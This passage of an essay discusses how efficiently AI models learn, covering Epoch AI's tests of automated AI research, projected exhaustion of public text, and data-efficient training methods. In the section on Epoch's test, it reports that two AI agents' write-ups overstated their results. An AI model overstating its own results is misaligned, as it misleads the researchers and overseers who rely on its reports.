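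What this training implies about scaling depends on whether it generalizes as Amodei expects. If practice with a thousand programs makes a model better at using the next one, the practice worked like a broad education. If it only makes the model good at those thousand, it has produced skill in Chollet's sense. Patel calls this an open empirical question, but he sees a hint in Amodei's remark to him that models may do worse on long contexts if they trained only on short ones. That would be a failure to generalize across length, which is weak evidence about generalizing across subjects.

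### Knowing a method and finding one

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research and have the automated researchers solve the sample-efficiency problem. The plan depends on whether models that learn inefficiently in training can still discover new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports early results from Epoch AI's test of this.

A model that proposes a good training method may have invented it or read about it. To rule out reading, Epoch chose a method published too late to be in the tested models' training text. In this method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It resembles a technique that Patel considers promising for learning on the job, which trains a model with no memory of a session to make the predictions it would make if it remembered the session. Epoch then asked AI agents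 to find a method that improved training as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization does, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task, and both already had information about the human method, as Owen (2026) notes in the full report.

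Without that last detail, the newer models would look like better researchers, and a reader might credit scaling. They may be better researchers, but this result can't show it. In Chollet's terms, they had more prior knowledge of the task, so they had less to work out. That may not matter to someone who wants a research assistant, since having read the literature makes an assistant more useful, but it does matter for judging whether AI can find a method nobody has published yet.

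The test also shows why knowing and acquiring are hard to separate in practice. A method that is new to this year's models will be in next year's training text, so a test like this eventually stops working and Epoch has to keep finding new examples. The results so far cover only one method, which the models might have missed for reasons specific to that method. The human researchers had also read widely, so it is fair to let the models train on general text and withhold only the answer.

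Epoch AI uses another approach in its test on Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative card game. One setting removes a card from the game and from all the reference materials, so a player can't rely on a strategy built around that card. In July and August 2026, Epoch also had people with different amounts of earlier experience play the game, so that a model can be compared with a beginner or a veteran. The test covers only the five-day introduction to a campaign of 20 to 25 in-game days, so it measures fairly short-term learning.

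### Running short of text

If models need trillions of words, developers may run out of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Patel's range for current training already reaches into the hundreds of trillions, though that includes some model-generated text. In *More learning, less data*, the machine-learning researcher Gu writes that many people who pretrain models believe the current approach may be reaching diminishing returns. Gu says researchers have long known about the gap between models and people but ignored it because scaling worked so well.

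Until recently, new text was so easy to get that developers generally preferred training on more of it to learning more from each page. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes this as a sign that easy improvements remain. The simplest is to train on the same text more than once. For up to about four passes, repeated text lowers a model's error almost as much as new text would.

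The essay describes a more elaborate method by Yang and colleagues, called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (2025). It has three steps:

1. Find pairs of related documents in the training text.
2. Train a model to write the second document of a pair when it is given the first.
3. Use that model to write new documents from the old ones, and add them to the training text.

Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens that included synthetic documents, achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given. The synthetic documents contain no new observations of the world. They let the model learn from connections between documents, which ordinary pretraining doesn't model directly because it predicts each document separately.

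Text without meaning can also help. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 160 million tokens from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, with a different random rule for each sequence. The network then learned ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from random weights. This initial training also helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. To predict the grids, a network has to work out each rule from the context, so the training seems to have developed some of the mechanisms for in-context learning, much as the brackets did in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

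The gains are smaller at the scale of a child's experience. Gülbahar and colleagues' recursive design repeats a block of the network, which adds computation per word without adding weights that could overfit. A small version trained on 10 million words averaged 46.2 on three tests with 16 repetitions, against 45.1 for the best ordinary transformer. More repetitions made it slightly worse.

Yang and colleagues' AI research system found that, with the same amount of text, restating a passage in different words teaches a model to use context differently than repeating it exactly does. If a story says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model can predict many later sentences just from having often seen "key" near "drawer". It learns to keep track of the key only if its training requires it. Applying such findings raised the system's overall score by 0.23 points. The improvement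 is tiny, but it came from an AI system doing research on sample efficiency, which is what the companies' plan requires.

Most of these methods need less text because they use more computation, and a brain appears to do the same. The game-playing program EfficientZero is the most extreme example. After two hours of practice on an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a person who had also practised for two hours, but it simulates dozens of steps for every step it takes in the real game. Patel says whether this makes it more efficient than a person depends on how one measures efficiency. Byrnes made a similar point about AlphaZero, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could imagine the rest, he would still want to know about the 40 million.

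If experience means information received from outside, the imagined games don't count, because the program already had everything it needed to generate them. They do count as practice, and generating them takes computation. A shortage of text would therefore hurt a developer with plenty of computing power less than you would expect from the raw totals. How much less is uncertain, because a program can simulate an Atari game far more accurately than a model can simulate the world that people write about.

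### Four verdicts

Larger models usually learn more from the same text and the same prompt, but they also usually train on more text. Whether they are more intelligent in Chollet's sense depends on which of these inputs we count against them. In the table, a prior that is "charged" lowers the intelligence score, as in Chollet's formula, while one "taken as given" does not, so only learning after training counts.

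| How we count pretraining | Does scaling raise intelligence? | Does a shortage of text matter? | Does training on many specific tasks count against the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As experience | Only if skill grows faster than the relevant training data. A larger model trained on the same text can qualify, but the gain is limited. | Yes. A learner that needs trillions of words stops improving when they run out, unless its methods improve. | Yes. Every useful lesson adds to the experience it needed. |
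| As a prior that we charge | Very little. A model that needs less from the prompt does so because it already contains more. | It limits skill. It doesn't lower the score, since extra text would also have added to the prior. | Yes, most of all when the test resembles the training tasks, because there is then little left to work out. |
| As a prior taken as given | Yes, if the larger model learns unfamiliar tasks from fewer examples. | Only if learning from a prompt stops improving without more text. | No, provided the test uses different tasks. If it uses the same ones, it measures no learning. |
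| As something between the two | Yes, to the extent that scaling builds a better ability to learn. Extra knowledge doesn't count. | Yes for knowledge. Less for the ability to learn, which artificial data can partly build. | Only to the extent that the training fails to carry over to other tasks. |
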